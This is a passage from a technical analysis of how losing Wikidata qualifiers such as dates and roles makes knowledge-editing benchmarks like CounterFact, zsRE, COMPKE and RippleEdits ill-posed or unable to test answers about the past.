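It also matters whether "most" refers to uses or to kinds of qualifier. In *Wikidata on MARS*, Patel-Schneider and Martin (2020) proposed rules for drawing conclusions from qualified statements. They expected software to ignore most qualifiers by default, but to combine dates so that a conclusion holds only when all its premises do. This doesn't contradict Patel-Schneider's earlier view, because a few kinds of qualifier, such as start and end times, can account for a large share of uses.

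### Rates for single relations

None of these totals shows how often the relations in zsRE or CounterFact have qualifiers. The overall share is an average over properties, weighted by how many statements each has:

share = Σ N(p) r(p) / Σ N(p)

where N(p) is the number of statements with property p, and r(p) is the proportion of them with at least one qualifier. Marriage is one of zsRE's relations, and "spouse" has 830,942 statements, about 0.05 per cent of Wikidata. If contributors removed every qualifier from every marriage, the overall figure of 20.4 per cent would fall by at most 0.05 of a percentage point.

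Most qualified statements in Wikidata are about scientific articles or stars. Falquet and Aljalbout counted 194.6 million statements in which "series ordinal" qualifies an author, an author's name or a cited work, and another 33.1 million that give the brightness of a star through a particular filter. Together these make up about 69 per cent of all qualified statements.

*SQuIREL* (2026), a method for measuring how richly Wikidata describes an entity, averages the number of qualifiers only over statements whose property permits them. Otherwise, a well-described person could look poorly described because many of their properties don't take qualifiers.

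Falquet and Aljalbout give rates by property for only one qualifier, "series ordinal". It appears on 94.7 per cent of "author" statements, 9.6 per cent of "spouse" statements and 1.6 per cent of "part of" statements. The "spouse" figure measures only how often somebody has numbered a marriage. The proportion of marriages with dates could be much higher or lower.

Dates can be far more common in some fields than they are overall. *Time in a Box* (2021) describes a part of Wikidata built around membership of sports teams. About 37 per cent of its 1.67 million training statements (624,745) have a date. This is an average over 126 relations, and the rate for team membership is probably higher. For heads of state, Wikidata's rule implies that every statement should have a date.

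Falquet and Aljalbout have published their counts for every pair of property and qualifier, so one could calculate rates for all 34 of CounterFact's relations. For "headquarters location", for example, one would divide the number of statements with a start time by the total for that property, then do the same for end times. The proportion with at least one of the dates lies between the larger of the two rates and their sum. A more exact figure would require the statements themselves, because many have both dates.

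### Truth and a single answer

Even a complete set of rates would not settle which qualifiers a benchmark needs. The taxonomy classifies qualifiers by their effect on meaning, but a test of a language model also needs to know which answer to mark as correct. Before removing a qualifier q from a statement (s, p, v)[Q], one can therefore ask two separate questions:

1. Is the main triple still true without q?
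2. Is v still the only correct answer to a question about s and p?

Under a common assumption, the answer to the first question would always be yes. Xiong, Nayyeri and colleagues (2023), in *Shrinking Embeddings for Hyper-Relational Knowledge Graphs*, call it qualifier monotonicity and built a model for predicting missing facts around it. Let A(s, p, Q) be the set of correct answers to a question about s and p with the qualifiers Q. The assumption is that

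if Q1 ⊆ Q2, then A(s, p, Q2) ⊆ A(s, p, Q1)

Adding a qualifier can only reduce the set of answers or leave it unchanged. Removing one could therefore create extra correct answers, but it could never make a correct answer wrong, so a true statement remains true when it loses any of its qualifiers.

Six examples show where this works:

| Main triple | Qualifier removed | Still true? | Still a single answer? |
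|---|---|---|---|
| (United Kingdom, head of government, Liz Truss) | Start and end time | Only about the past | No, unless the question means "now", and then it is Andy Burnham |
| (Cyrillic script, creator, Constantine of Preslav) | Sourcing circumstances: hypothesis | Unknown | Unknown |
| (Se7en, review score, 83%) | Reviewed by: Rotten Tomatoes | Yes, as one score among others | No |
| (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich) | Academic degree: doctorate | Yes | No |
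| (2001: A Space Odyssey, cast member, Keir Dullea) | Character role: David Bowman | Yes | No |
| (Albert Einstein, place of birth, Ulm) | Country: Germany | Yes | Yes |

Monotonicity holds automatically for a search of stored records. A search for British heads of government whose term ended on 25 October 2022 finds Truss. Without the date, it finds Truss and all the others.

Ordinary questions work differently, because a question without a date usually has an implied one. "Who is the head of government of the United Kingdom?" refers to the present, so the set of correct answers in December 2026 is {Andy Burnham}. Adding "on 1 October 2022" changes it to {Liz Truss}, which is not a subset of the first. Leaving out the date replaces one restriction with another. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) therefore has to change the tense in its prompts about leaders, chief executives and coaches.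 Its standard question uses "is", and the dated version uses "was". Monotonicity does hold if the undated question means "Who has ever been head of government?", but few people would read CounterFact's present-tense prompts that way.

The Cyrillic script is a more serious exception. The full statement can be true because the hypothesis exists, even if Constantine had nothing to do with the script. Removing the qualifier turns a report of that hypothesis into a claim that he created the script. The right answer to "Who created the Cyrillic script?" is then also unclear, because nothing in the triple shows that the question is open. Xiong and colleagues recognise a similar problem in a footnote. They exclude qualifiers such as "said by", since a claim does not become true because a politician made it. Their assumption therefore covers only qualifiers that describe or limit an accepted fact.

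*WikiFactDiff* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2024) uses the review score of the film *Se7en* as an example of an incomplete triple. Without the name of the review site, the triple is still true in a weak sense, since somebody did give the film 83 per cent. But another site will have its own score, and a question that doesn't name the site could have either score as its answer. Ammar Khodja and colleagues removed every triple with a restrictive qualifier from their data, except those whose restrictive qualifiers were dates.

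Einstein's degrees, an example Xiong and colleagues use, fit the assumption exactly. Asking where he earned his doctorate narrows his two universities to one. The qualifier doesn't affect the answer to the first question in the removal test, but it determines the answer to the second.

The same is true of roles. Keir Dullea is in the cast of *2001* whether or not the statement names his character, David Bowman, so Falquet and Aljalbout class "character role" as additional. But "Who is in the cast of *2001*?" has many correct answers, while "Who plays David Bowman in *2001*?" has one. Wikidata's single-value check accounts for this difference, because a separator only has to distinguish two values, whether or not it affects their truth. A benchmark builder who kept only the context qualifiers would preserve Truss's dates but lose Dullea's role and Einstein's doctorate. An edit to either of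 those facts could then lack a single correct answer.

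## When an edit without qualifiers has no definite right answer

If an edit request leaves the right answer open, the benchmark is at fault, and no editing method can make up for it. The request (United Kingdom, head of government, Keir Starmer → Andy Burnham) specifies who the British prime minister is today, but not who was prime minister in 2025, because it fits both a history in which Starmer left office in 2026 and one in which he never held it.

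### What makes an edit ill-posed

A reading of an edit request is an account of what changed, dates included, that fits the request. For a probe x about the edited subject and relation, let A_i(x) be the set of right answers under reading i. The request is ill-posed for x if

A_i(x) ≠ A_j(x) for some readings i and j that fit the request

The same request can therefore be ill-posed for one probe and well-posed for another. A request with several right answers is still well-posed if every reading gives the same set. For example, the answer to "Which cities are twinned with Tirana?" is a list. A benchmark that accepts only one city from an agreed list has a marking error, but the request is still well-posed.

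It is easy to confuse ill-posed edits with three other kinds:

- A false edit makes the model give an answer that is untrue in the real world. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome is false, but afterwards "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" has a definite answer.
- An unrealistic edit describes a change that would hardly happen. Ammar Khodja and colleagues give the example of changing Einstein's field from physics to biology, and wonder whether E = mc² would then be a result of biology. A more plausible field, such as chemistry, would leave just as much open about the edited fact.
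- A hard edit has a definite answer that editing methods often miss. After the edit to Burnham, the answer to "Where was the British prime minister born?" should change too. If the model still gives Starmer's birthplace, the method has failed.

The edit from Starmer to Burnham is true, realistic and simple, yet it is ill-posed for a question about 2025.

### Correction, succession and addition

Three readings of an edit without qualifiers cover most cases. Let O(t) be the set of right objects for s and r at time t before the edit, and O'(t) the set after it.

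- **Correction:** o was never true. Whenever O(t) contains o, O'(t) contains o\* instead.
- **Succession:** o was true until a date d. O'(t) = O(t) before d, and from d onwards o\* takes the place of o.
- **Addition:** both are true. Whenever O(t) contains o, O'(t) = O(t) ∪ {o\*}.

A correction has the same effect as a succession whose date d is o's start date. The two readings give the same answers about the present and differ only for the period between o's start date and the real d. For Starmer and Burnham, that period is 5 July 2024 to 20 July 2026.

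Wikidata represents a correction, a succession and an addition differently. To correct a value, a contributor deprecates or deletes the old statement. For a succession, the contributor adds an end time to the old statement and a start time to the new one. After an addition, neither statement has an end time. The direct triples preserve only some of these differences. An addition produces a triple for each person, but a correction and a succession both produce a single triple for Burnham if somebody has given his statement the preferred rank.

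| Question | Correction | Succession | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is prime minister? | Burnham | Burnham | Starmer and Burnham |
| Who was prime minister in 2021? | Johnson | Johnson | Johnson |
| Who was prime minister in 2025? | Burnham | Starmer | Starmer and Burnham |
| Who came before Burnham? | Sunak | Starmer | Sunak |

*Keir Starmer's final speech as Prime Minister* and the Prime Minister's Office's *Andy Burnham's first speech as Prime Minister* (2026), both delivered on 20 July 2026, show that the real change was a succession. All three readings give the same answer for 2021 because Boris Johnson was in office for the whole year. But an editor can only work this out by knowing when Starmer's term began, which the request doesn't include. Someone who treated the triple as timeless might expect "Burnham" for 2021 as well.

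The addition column gives the answers for the case where Burnham and Starmer shared the office from July 2024. If Burnham had joined Starmer only in 2026, the answer for 2025 would be Starmer alone, so an edit that adds an officeholder also needs a date.

Two more edits show how this works for a place and a degree. The first, a CounterFact record, changes Gazi University's location from Ankara to Glasgow, on the assumption that any move took place after 2021. The second, an invented request, replaces the University of Zurich with the University of Vienna in Einstein's education.

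| Edit | Question | Correction | Succession | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gazi University: Ankara → Glasgow | Where are its headquarters? | Glasgow | Glasgow | Ankara and Glasgow |
| | Where were they in 2021? | Glasgow | Ankara | Ankara and Glasgow |
| | Where were they before Glasgow? | Nowhere else | Ankara | Nowhere else |
| Einstein: Zurich → Vienna | At which universities did he study? | ETH Zurich and Vienna | ETH Zurich, Zurich and Vienna | ETH Zurich, Zurich and Vienna |
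| | Where did he earn his doctorate? | Vienna, if the degree moves too | Zurich | Zurich |
| | Which university came before Vienna? | ETH Zurich | Zurich | Depends on the dates |

The headquarters example works like the premiership one. Education is different because a statement that someone studied at a university stays true after they leave. If Einstein had moved from Zurich to Vienna, he would still have studied at Zurich, so a succession and an addition give the same list of universities. Even someone who knows that the edit is a correction has to guess whether Einstein's doctorate moves to Vienna too. Similarly, a request to replace Keir Dullea in the cast of *2001* with another actor doesn't specify whether the new actor plays David Bowman.

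Sometimes a request doesn't identify which statement to change. George C. Scott married Colleen Dewhurst twice, so a request to replace Dewhurst as his spouse could apply to either marriage or both. In the version of zsRE that the ROME paper uses, records don't include the old object. If such a record gave Joachim Sauer as the new answer to "Who did Angela Merkel marry?", it would be unclear whether Ulrich Merkel should remain a correct answer.

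### Which relations allow which readings

The relation rules out some readings in advance. Write r(s, o, t) for "o is a right object for s and r at time t". A relation has one value for ever if

r(s, o, t) and r(s, o', t') together imply o = o'

for any two times t and t'. It is time-functional if

r(s, o, t) and r(s, o', t) together imply o = o'

so that two different objects can't both be right at the same time. Ammar Khodja and colleagues define this condition, which they call "temporal functional", and list population, life expectancy, the capital of a country and head of state as examples. Every relation with one value for ever also meets it, so the table below uses "time-functional" only for relations whose value can change. A relation that meets neither condition is many-valued.

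| Kind of relation | Possible readings | In CounterFact | In zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value for ever | Correction | Place of birth | Year a tank entered service |
| Time-functional | Correction, succession | Headquarters location | Capital; "Who is x married to?" |
| Many-valued | All three | Twin city, profession, field of work, musical genre | University attended; "Who did x marry?" |

Marriage appears twice because zsRE asks about it in both the present and the past tense.

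The profession example comes from *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, by Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024). They found a CounterFact prompt about Tom Hanks's profession with "actor" as its only correct answer, while a Google search gave them 13 professions. They conclude that prompts like this are unsuitable for testing edits. They also criticise zsRE for including the vague claim "Los Angeles is known for its food", labelled false, but that example probably belongs to another dataset, since zsRE consists of questions and answers, not true-or-false claims.

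The classification describes most but not all subjects. For instance, San Marino always has two heads of state, so a request to change one of them could be an addition.

For real updates, the best guess is usually that the new object replaces the old one. Ammar Khodja and colleagues sorted 327,688 changes in Wikidata between January 2021 and February 2023. Most involve a new entity or a relation that had no earlier value. Of the rest, 32,875 replaced one object with another, 2,798 only ended old facts, and 1,533 added an object and kept at least one existing object. Replacements outnumber additions to existing objects by about 21 to 1.

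However, population updates account for much of that ratio. To build a smaller test set, Ammar Khodja and colleagues kept one population update in 14, which reduced the replacements from 32,875 to 10,412. About 24,200 of the original replacements must therefore have been population figures. Without these, some 8,700 replacements remain, and additions make up 15 per cent of the two groups combined. Someone who always assumed that a new value replaces the old one would be wrong up to one time in seven. CounterFact doesn't account for additions, since all its edits are replacements.

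### Does losing the qualifiers make an edit ill-posed?

The case against the benchmarks has four premises:

1. An edit request contains a subject, a relation and two objects, but no qualifiers.
2. For some relations, such a request fits several readings.
3. Those readings give different right answers to some probes about the edited fact.
4. If the builders had kept the qualifiers, only one reading would remain.

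Dropping the qualifiers would then be what makes these edits ill-posed.

Under the benchmarks' format, edit requests never have qualifiers. A request can be read in several ways if the relation's value can change or if the relation allows more than one value, but a request about a place of birth has only one reading. Whether different readings lead to different answers depends on the probe, as the questions about today and 2025 illustrate.

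The claim that qualifiers would leave only one reading holds for Starmer and Burnham, whose statements have dates that show a succession, but it is weaker for CounterFact, whose new objects are invented. Wikidata may have a start time for Gazi University's headquarters in Ankara, but it has no statement that places them in Glasgow, so somebody would have to make up a date for the move. For an invented edit, the problem is more that the format has no place for a date than that the builders lost one. Qualifiers also don't show whether an edit is a correction.

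Defenders of the benchmarks have three good replies, and each covers different relations.

Because "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" is in the present tense, people normally take it to be about now. Whether an edit corrects the old value or records that a new one has succeeded it, the answer for the present is the same. Edits to time-functional relations, which have only one value at a time, therefore have a definite right answer as long as every probe is in the present tense. The tense doesn't help with professions or twin cities, which can have several values today.

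Whether a present-tense statement is true also depends on its date. In June 2026, *A decade of chaos* (The Business Times, 2026) correctly described Keir Starmer as prime minister while Britain prepared for its seventh prime minister in a decade. In October, *UK Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (Petrov, 2026) correctly named Andy Burnham. A benchmark that relies on the present tense needs to state its date, at least for real facts.

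The benchmark's builders also can't assume that every template is in the present tense. Elazar and colleagues, who wrote the templates that CounterFact uses, accepted some changes of tense as paraphrases. In a sample of 100 pairs, ten included a change of tense, such as "[X] is developed by [Y]" and "[X] was developed by [Y]". Such a change is harmless for a video game, whose developer rarely changes, but it could make a former owner the right answer when the template is about who owns a company.

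If the many-to-one filter leaves each subject with only one object, an edit cannot be an addition. An edit to a relation whose value never changes can then only be a correction, so it has a definite right answer. An edit to a time-functional relation, which has one value at a time, could still be either a correction or a succession, because the filter ignores time. A strict filter would exclude many-valued relations, but CounterFact contains several.

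Together, the present tense and a strict filter would give a definite right answer to every question about the current value of a time-functional relation. Such questions make up a large part of what CounterFact tests.

**Counterfactual edits test a mechanism.** CounterFact is meant to test whether a method changes what the model has learned or only its choice of words. For this purpose, researchers can stipulate that o\* is the new answer. Gazi University never moved, so the edit needs no date for the move. With this stipulation, edits to all three kinds of relation have a definite right answer for present-tense prompts, because o\* is right under every reading. Many-valued relations also need the stipulation that o\* replaces o, because otherwise a model that still prefers o is not wrong.

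Some evidence suggests that results from such tests carry over to real changes. Ammar Khodja and colleagues ran five editing methods on their 10,412 real replacements, and the results mostly agreed with those from CounterFact, although ROME's lead over MEND was smaller. They did not test additions. Hase and colleagues object that nearly all editing tests change true answers into false ones. Earlier research had found this easier than correcting a model's mistakes, so high scores on invented edits may overstate how well a method corrects errors.

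The stipulation also matters more once a method actively suppresses the old answer. Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, train a model to increase the margin

log p(new answer | x) − log p(old answer | x)

They then measure how often the model still gives the old answer to a paraphrase, and call this the retention of "outdated" knowledge. On CounterFact, their method reduced this rate to 1.28 per cent in a model with four billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, left it at 9.81 per cent.

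Their opening example is the chief executive of Amazon, where the old answer, Jeff Bezos, is out of date. CounterFact's old answers are mostly still true, and for a profession or a twin city the old and new answers could both be right. If the edit is read as an addition, the ideal edit would leave the old answer alone, and this score would count that as a failure. If it is read as a succession, suppressing the old answer is right for "who is" questions but could damage the model's answers to "who was" questions.

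### Missing context and the consequences of an edit

An edit request lacks context as well as qualifiers. Hase and colleagues list this among twelve open problems with model editing. In their example, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in" and the new answer is "London". A person who heard this in conversation would know who was speaking and what they had already discussed, but an editing method receives only the prompt and the answer.

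Qualifiers could supply part of this context, such as a date or a role, but the source of a claim belongs in a Wikidata reference. Hase and colleagues consider the source important because developers may want a model to accept any edit from someone they trust but to resist false claims from an unreliable user. Whether the model should accept a request could then depend on who makes it.

They also discuss edits whose consequences are unclear. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from some other country. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, we wouldn't know the new address. Adding a start time wouldn't resolve the uncertainty in either case.

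CounterFact has a similar case in record 1338, which moves Liberty Island to Scotland. After an edit with ROME, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond, while GPT-J mentioned Edinburgh's castle. Both descriptions fit the request. The question "Where is Liberty Island?" still has a definite answer, but the edit doesn't determine which surroundings are right.

To obtain definite answers about consequences, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world:

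1. They took entities and ten relations from Wikidata and linked the relations in five pairs. For example, where somebody studied affects their likely occupation.
2. They generated sentences from these rules and trained a language model on them from scratch.
3. They fitted a Bayesian model, which calculates how probabilities should change with new evidence, to the same sentences.
4. After each edit, they compared the language model's probabilities with the Bayesian ones.

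The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from the Bayesian model's, and the edits carried over poorly to related facts. Hase and colleagues chose the links between facts themselves, so they knew the right probabilities exactly, which is impossible for facts about Obama and Trudeau. But their sentences contain only a subject, a relation and an object. The Bayesian model treats an edit as further evidence about a world that doesn't change, which is closest to a correction. Their test doesn't cover a world in which one fact is true until July and another afterwards.

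### Edits to a set of answers

Cheng, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *COMPKE*, deal directly with many-valued relations. They write an edit as (s, r, O → O'), where O and O' are sets of objects, and divide it into three operations:

- addition: O' \ O, the objects that are new
- deletion: O \ O', the objects that disappear
- retention: O ∩ O', the objects that stay

This format distinguishes adding a person, as in {Starmer} → {Starmer, Burnham}, from replacing one, as in {Starmer} → {Burnham}. But the sets have no dates, so the format can't distinguish a succession, where Burnham took over from Starmer, from a correction, where Starmer was the wrong answer all along.

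Cheng and colleagues took popular facts from Wikidata and discarded those that GPT-3.5 couldn't recall. They combined the remaining facts into multi-step questions, changed some of the sets at random, and had GPT-4o mini write three wordings of each question. The benchmark has 11,924 questions, 9,697 of which involve a single edit.

One question is which filming locations *Christine* and *Pacific Heights* have in common. The edit changes the locations for *Christine* from {Los Angeles} to {San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York}. The locations for *Pacific Heights* remain {San Francisco, Los Angeles}, so the right answer changes from {Los Angeles} to {San Francisco, Los Angeles}.

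Let A be the set of right answers before the edit, A' the set afterwards, and M the set of answers that the edited model gives. The two scores are

augment accuracy = |M ∩ (A' \ A)| / |A' \ A|

retain accuracy = |M ∩ (A' ∩ A)| / |A' ∩ A|

and overall accuracy is their average. Neither score includes A \ A', the answers that should disappear, so the benchmark makes deletions but never checks them. Wrong extras also cost nothing. A model that added New York to its answer about the two films would still get full marks.

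This affected the results. On the small model Qwen2.5-3B, MEMIT, an extension of ROME that makes many edits at once, scored 22.43 per cent after single edits. MeLLo, which stores edits outside the model and splits a question into steps, scored 3.83 per cent. Cheng and colleagues attributed MEMIT's lead largely to overfitting, meaning that the edited model repeated the new objects even when they did not fit the question.

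In one case, the edit changed Ted Schroeder's places of education to the Wharton School and the University of Cambridge. When asked which institutions Schroeder and Laurene Powell Jobs had both attended, the model named Wharton and Cambridge. Only Wharton was correct, but the model still received a perfect augment score.

The highest overall accuracy after single edits was 47.05 per cent, for MeLLo on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4o mini, the best method was PokeMQA, which also stores edits outside the model, at 39.47 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives that figure for MeLLo, which scored 23.63 per cent.) These models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

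The queries behind COMPKE retrieve direct triples, so its facts have no qualifiers. Its most frequent relation is "cast member", with 2,548 occurrences, and "educated at" is fourth, with 1,279, but the sets contain no roles or degrees. "Head of government" occurs only 34 times.

For education, the sets sometimes settle the reading anyway. Nobody can stop having attended Stanford, so removing it from Schroeder's record must be a correction. For a job, both readings remain possible. Another example changes Microsoft's managers from {John, Smith, Dave} to {Smith, Eden, Keyes}. John may have left or may never have worked there. (Cheng and colleagues list only John as deleted, but by their own definition Dave is too.)

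They also had to remove conflicts between edits. If two edits in a batch gave the same subject and relation different new sets, they kept one at random. This makes sense for invented facts without dates. With real changes, the rule would treat the change from Sunak to Starmer and the change from Starmer to Burnham as a conflict and discard one, although both happened, two years apart.

When Ammar Khodja and colleagues checked their own data, they found 2,167 groups of triples with the same subject and relation in which an object appeared more than once, sometimes with contradictory labels such as "obsolete" and "static". They treated these as anomalies to repair. Some may have been errors, but a footballer who left a club and later rejoined it could produce the same pattern, because the first spell is over and the second is still running.

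## What a triple benchmark cannot check

Asking every question in the present tense gives many edits a definite answer but leaves the edited model's answers about the past unchecked. Suppose two edited models both name Andy Burnham as the British prime minister. When asked who held the office in May 2025, one still answers Keir Starmer and the other answers Burnham, so the second model's edit has overwritten two years of history. Both models would get full marks on a benchmark with only present-tense questions.

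The answer for 2025 is then untestable. A property is untestable in a benchmark if two edited models can differ in it and still get the same result on every probe. This is a separate problem from an ill-posed request. If the request includes Burnham's start date, the right answer for May 2025 is clearly Starmer, but the benchmark still can't test for that answer if no probe includes a date. A benchmark could also ask about 2025 after an undated request, but that question would have no definite right answer.

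### The four kinds of prompt in CounterFact

A qualifier can give a date, a role or a place. An example with a place is IBM's German website, which Falquet and Aljalbout list as an official website of IBM that applies only to Germany. CounterFact's four kinds of prompt could reveal the following about such details:

| Prompt | Date | Role | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Only whether the new object is preferred now | Nothing | Only a place that is itself the object, such as Glasgow |
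| Paraphrase | The same, or an unspecified past if the tense changes | Nothing | The same |
| Neighbourhood | Nothing about the edited fact | Nothing | Whether other subjects keep their old place |
| Generation | Any date the model happens to write | Any role it happens to write | Any place it happens to write |

Adding a date to the edited prompt would be of limited help because of how CounterFact scores answers. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) describes the scoring as a multiple-choice test between the old object and the new one. After the edit from Starmer to Burnham, the right answer to "Who was prime minister in 2021?" is Boris Johnson, who is not among the options. The score would only show which of the two wrong names has the higher probability under the model.

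Some paraphrases begin with extra text unrelated to the fact. Pohl and colleagues print one in which a sentence about an army training camp near Asahan comes before "Leonardo Balada worked in". A date would have fitted in the same position.

Generation prompts are more promising, since a model that continues "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating" can add that the university moved in 2021. Meng and colleagues score the continuation by comparing its words with those in Wikipedia articles about other subjects that share the new object. The score gives rare words more weight but doesn't take word order into account, so "The university moved from Ankara to Glasgow" and "The university moved from Glasgow to Ankara" get the same score.

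A human reader would notice differences that a triple benchmark cannot check. Meng and colleagues had 15 volunteers compare passages for 50 edits, but only on fluency and fit with the new fact. They read the outputs more closely themselves. After an edit that made the musician Garth Knox a native of Frankfurt, one model wrote that his family had moved to Germany in the 1980s. They noted that this suggests a move without placing his birth in Frankfurt.

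Other benchmarks score generated text and count an answer as correct if the expected name appears anywhere in the first few dozen words. In one case that Pohl and colleagues found, the prompt was "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" and the expected answer was Rome. The model described his career in the Italian parliament and then stated that he was born in Rome, which was enough to pass. This scoring method would not detect a wrong date or role either.

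### Neighbours with outdated answers

Each neighbourhood prompt has an expected answer that the edit should not change. Meng and colleagues took these answers from Wikidata without filtering by date, and a stored answer can go out of date even if it was current when it was collected.

One neighbour of Gazi University is Agricultural Bank, with Ankara as the expected answer. If the bank moved to Istanbul, the score for this record would rarely change, because the test only compares Ankara with Glasgow, and a model with up-to-date information would probably still give Ankara the higher probability. But if the edit had placed the university in Istanbul instead, the same model would correctly give Istanbul the higher probability for the bank, and the benchmark would count that correct answer as damage from the edit.

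Using the past tense can keep a prompt's answer from going out of date. Another neighbourhood prompt is "Carlo Rovelli was employed in", and its answer, Pittsburgh, stays true wherever Rovelli works now.

Before any edit, GPT-2 XL passed only 78.1 per cent of neighbourhood prompts and GPT-J passed 83.0 per cent. Most of the failures are probably due to facts missing from these small models, but the score does not distinguish those failures from outdated answers.

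In zsRE, the answers to the unrelated questions can go out of date faster. One question asks the age of the actress who plays Phyllis in the soap opera *The Young and the Restless*, and the stored answer is "age 44", which is correct for any one actress for only a year. An outdated answer does no harm if the test compares the model's answers before and after the edit, as Mitchell and colleagues did. Meng and colleagues instead measured accuracy against the stored answer, so their test would mark a model wrong for giving her current age.

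### Edits that the format cannot express

Better probes would not help with changes that nobody can request in the first place. A change to a full statement has the form

(s, r, o)[Q] → (s, r, o')[Q']

where Q and Q' are the qualifiers before and after. If only the qualifiers change, then o' = o, and the request becomes "replace o with o". CounterFact's condition for success would then be P'(o | x) > P'(o | x), which no model can meet.

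| Change | Full statement | Problem for a triple |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an end date | (United Kingdom, head of government, Keir Starmer)[end time: 20 June 2026 → 20 July 2026] | Old and new triples are identical |
| Correct a role | (2001: A Space Odyssey, cast member, Keir Dullea)[character role: Frank Poole → David Bowman] | Old and new triples are identical |
| End a fact with no successor | (George C. Scott, spouse, Colleen Dewhurst)[end time: none → 1965] | There is no new object |
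| Resume an earlier fact | (George C. Scott, spouse, Colleen Dewhurst)[start time: 1967] | The new object is the old one |

Aljalbout and colleagues give the full statement for Scott's first marriage to Dewhurst, including the qualifier "end cause: divorce". Between the divorce in 1965 and the remarriage in 1967, the right answer to "Who is George C. Scott's wife?" was nobody. CounterFact cannot include an edit that changes the answer to nobody, because it draws each new object from those that already occur with the relation. WikiFactDiff contains thousands of such changes.

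zsRE offers a partial way round the problem with dates. It can change the year in which the Panzer 58 entered service because the year is the object of that triple. To correct Starmer's end date in the same way, "Keir Starmer's premiership" would have to be a subject in its own right.

### Consequences that hold only for a time

An edit usually affects other facts, such as the birthplace of the British prime minister. To derive these effects correctly, a program needs a rule for the qualifiers as well as for the triples.

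Marriage is symmetric, so Dewhurst's marriage to Scott has the same dates and end cause as Scott's marriage to Dewhurst. Other inferences require changing the qualifiers. Barack Obama became US president on 20 January 2009 and replaced George W. Bush. From this statement, Aljalbout and colleagues infer that Bush's presidency ended that day and that Obama replaced him. They add that in some countries a new president takes office later, so the previous president's end date would be uncertain.

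When a conclusion depends on two dated facts, it holds only while both do. Falquet and Aljalbout write this as

(s1, p1, v1)[T1] ∧ (s2, p2, v2)[T2] ∧ intersects(T1, T2) → (s3, p3, v3)[intersection(T1, T2)]

where T1 and T2 are the periods in which the two premises are true. If T1 runs from a1 to b1 and T2 from a2 to b2, they overlap when

max(a1, a2) ≤ min(b1, b2)

and the conclusion holds from max(a1, a2) to min(b1, b2).

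Aljalbout and colleagues apply this to colonial America:

1. The Province of North Carolina was part of the Southern Colonies from 10 May 1775 to 4 July 1776.
2. The Southern Colonies were part of the British Empire from 9 June 1732 to 4 July 1776.
3. The later start is 10 May 1775 and the earlier end is 4 July 1776, so the periods overlap.
4. North Carolina was therefore part of the British Empire from 10 May 1775 to 4 July 1776.

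The rule shows that the conclusion was true in that period, but not that it was false at other times. North Carolina was a British colony long before 1775. A benchmark could use the rule to find right answers for dates inside the overlap, but marking an answer for an earlier date as wrong would require other evidence.

If the two periods don't overlap, the conclusion doesn't follow. Donald Trump was married to Marla Maples from 1993 to 1999 and first became president in 2017. A program given only the triples for the presidency and the marriage would conclude that Maples was the wife of a sitting president. If it also had the dates, it would reject that conclusion because the later start, 2017, comes after the earlier end, 1999.

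Missing dates are harder to handle. Falquet and Aljalbout assume that a missing start or end date typically means the period has no limit on that side. This works for the location of the 1969 Woodstock festival, which can't change. But they also cite the Aletsch Glacier, whose thickness is listed as 900 metres with no date, even though glaciers shrink. A program that treated this figure as permanent would draw false conclusions about the glacier in other centuries.

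Nor should every qualifier carry over. Patel-Schneider and Martin would normally leave out details such as the location of an event.

### RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark of such consequences, RippleEdits. They took 2,000 recently changed triples from Wikidata, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, and wrote templates and rules by hand for 54 relations. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average, of six kinds:

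- **Logical generalisation:** facts that follow from the edit by a rule, such as a new mother for the subject's siblings.
- **Compositionality I:** facts about the new object, such as the profession of the subject's new sibling.
- **Compositionality II:** facts that reach the edit through another subject, such as the siblings of the founder of Prince's record label.
- **Subject aliasing:** the same fact under another name for the subject.
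- **Preservation:** other objects that should remain when the edit adds one.
- **Relation specificity:** facts about the subject that the edit should not affect.

The preservation questions in RippleEdits fill one gap in CounterFact by checking that existing objects remain after an edit adds a new one. After an edit gives Prince a new sibling, for example, a question can ask for one of his other siblings. RippleEdits has only about one such question for every two edits. Its edits can only replace an object or add one, so they can't end a fact without replacing it.

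The rules, as Cohen and colleagues describe them, have no dates. One of them is

(e, sibling, e') ∧ (e', mother, z) → (e, mother, z)

which doesn't need any, since people don't change mothers. (It does fail for half-siblings who share only a father.) But Cohen and colleagues also use the example of Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, which should change the league he plays in and perhaps the country he lives in. Those consequences begin on the day of the move. Without dates, RippleEdits can test whether the model has updated Messi's league, but not whether it still gives the French league for 2022.

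Cohen and colleagues use only the dates on which contributors changed Wikidata. They count a triple as recent if somebody changed it in the 250 days after July 2022, so a medieval marriage could count as recent if a contributor added it that autumn. Their diagram of the procedure starts from the triple (Bill Gates, spouse, Melinda Gates), although the couple had divorced in 2021. It then replaces Melinda Gates with Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, an Italian noblewoman who died centuries before Bill Gates was born. This is allowed as a counterfactual, but any questions about the life of Gates's spouse would then combine facts from periods that never overlapped.

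Cohen and colleagues checked 200 test questions by hand and judged all of them sound, meaning that the types matched. No question asked for the capital of a person, for example. They did not check whether the facts behind an answer were true at the same time.

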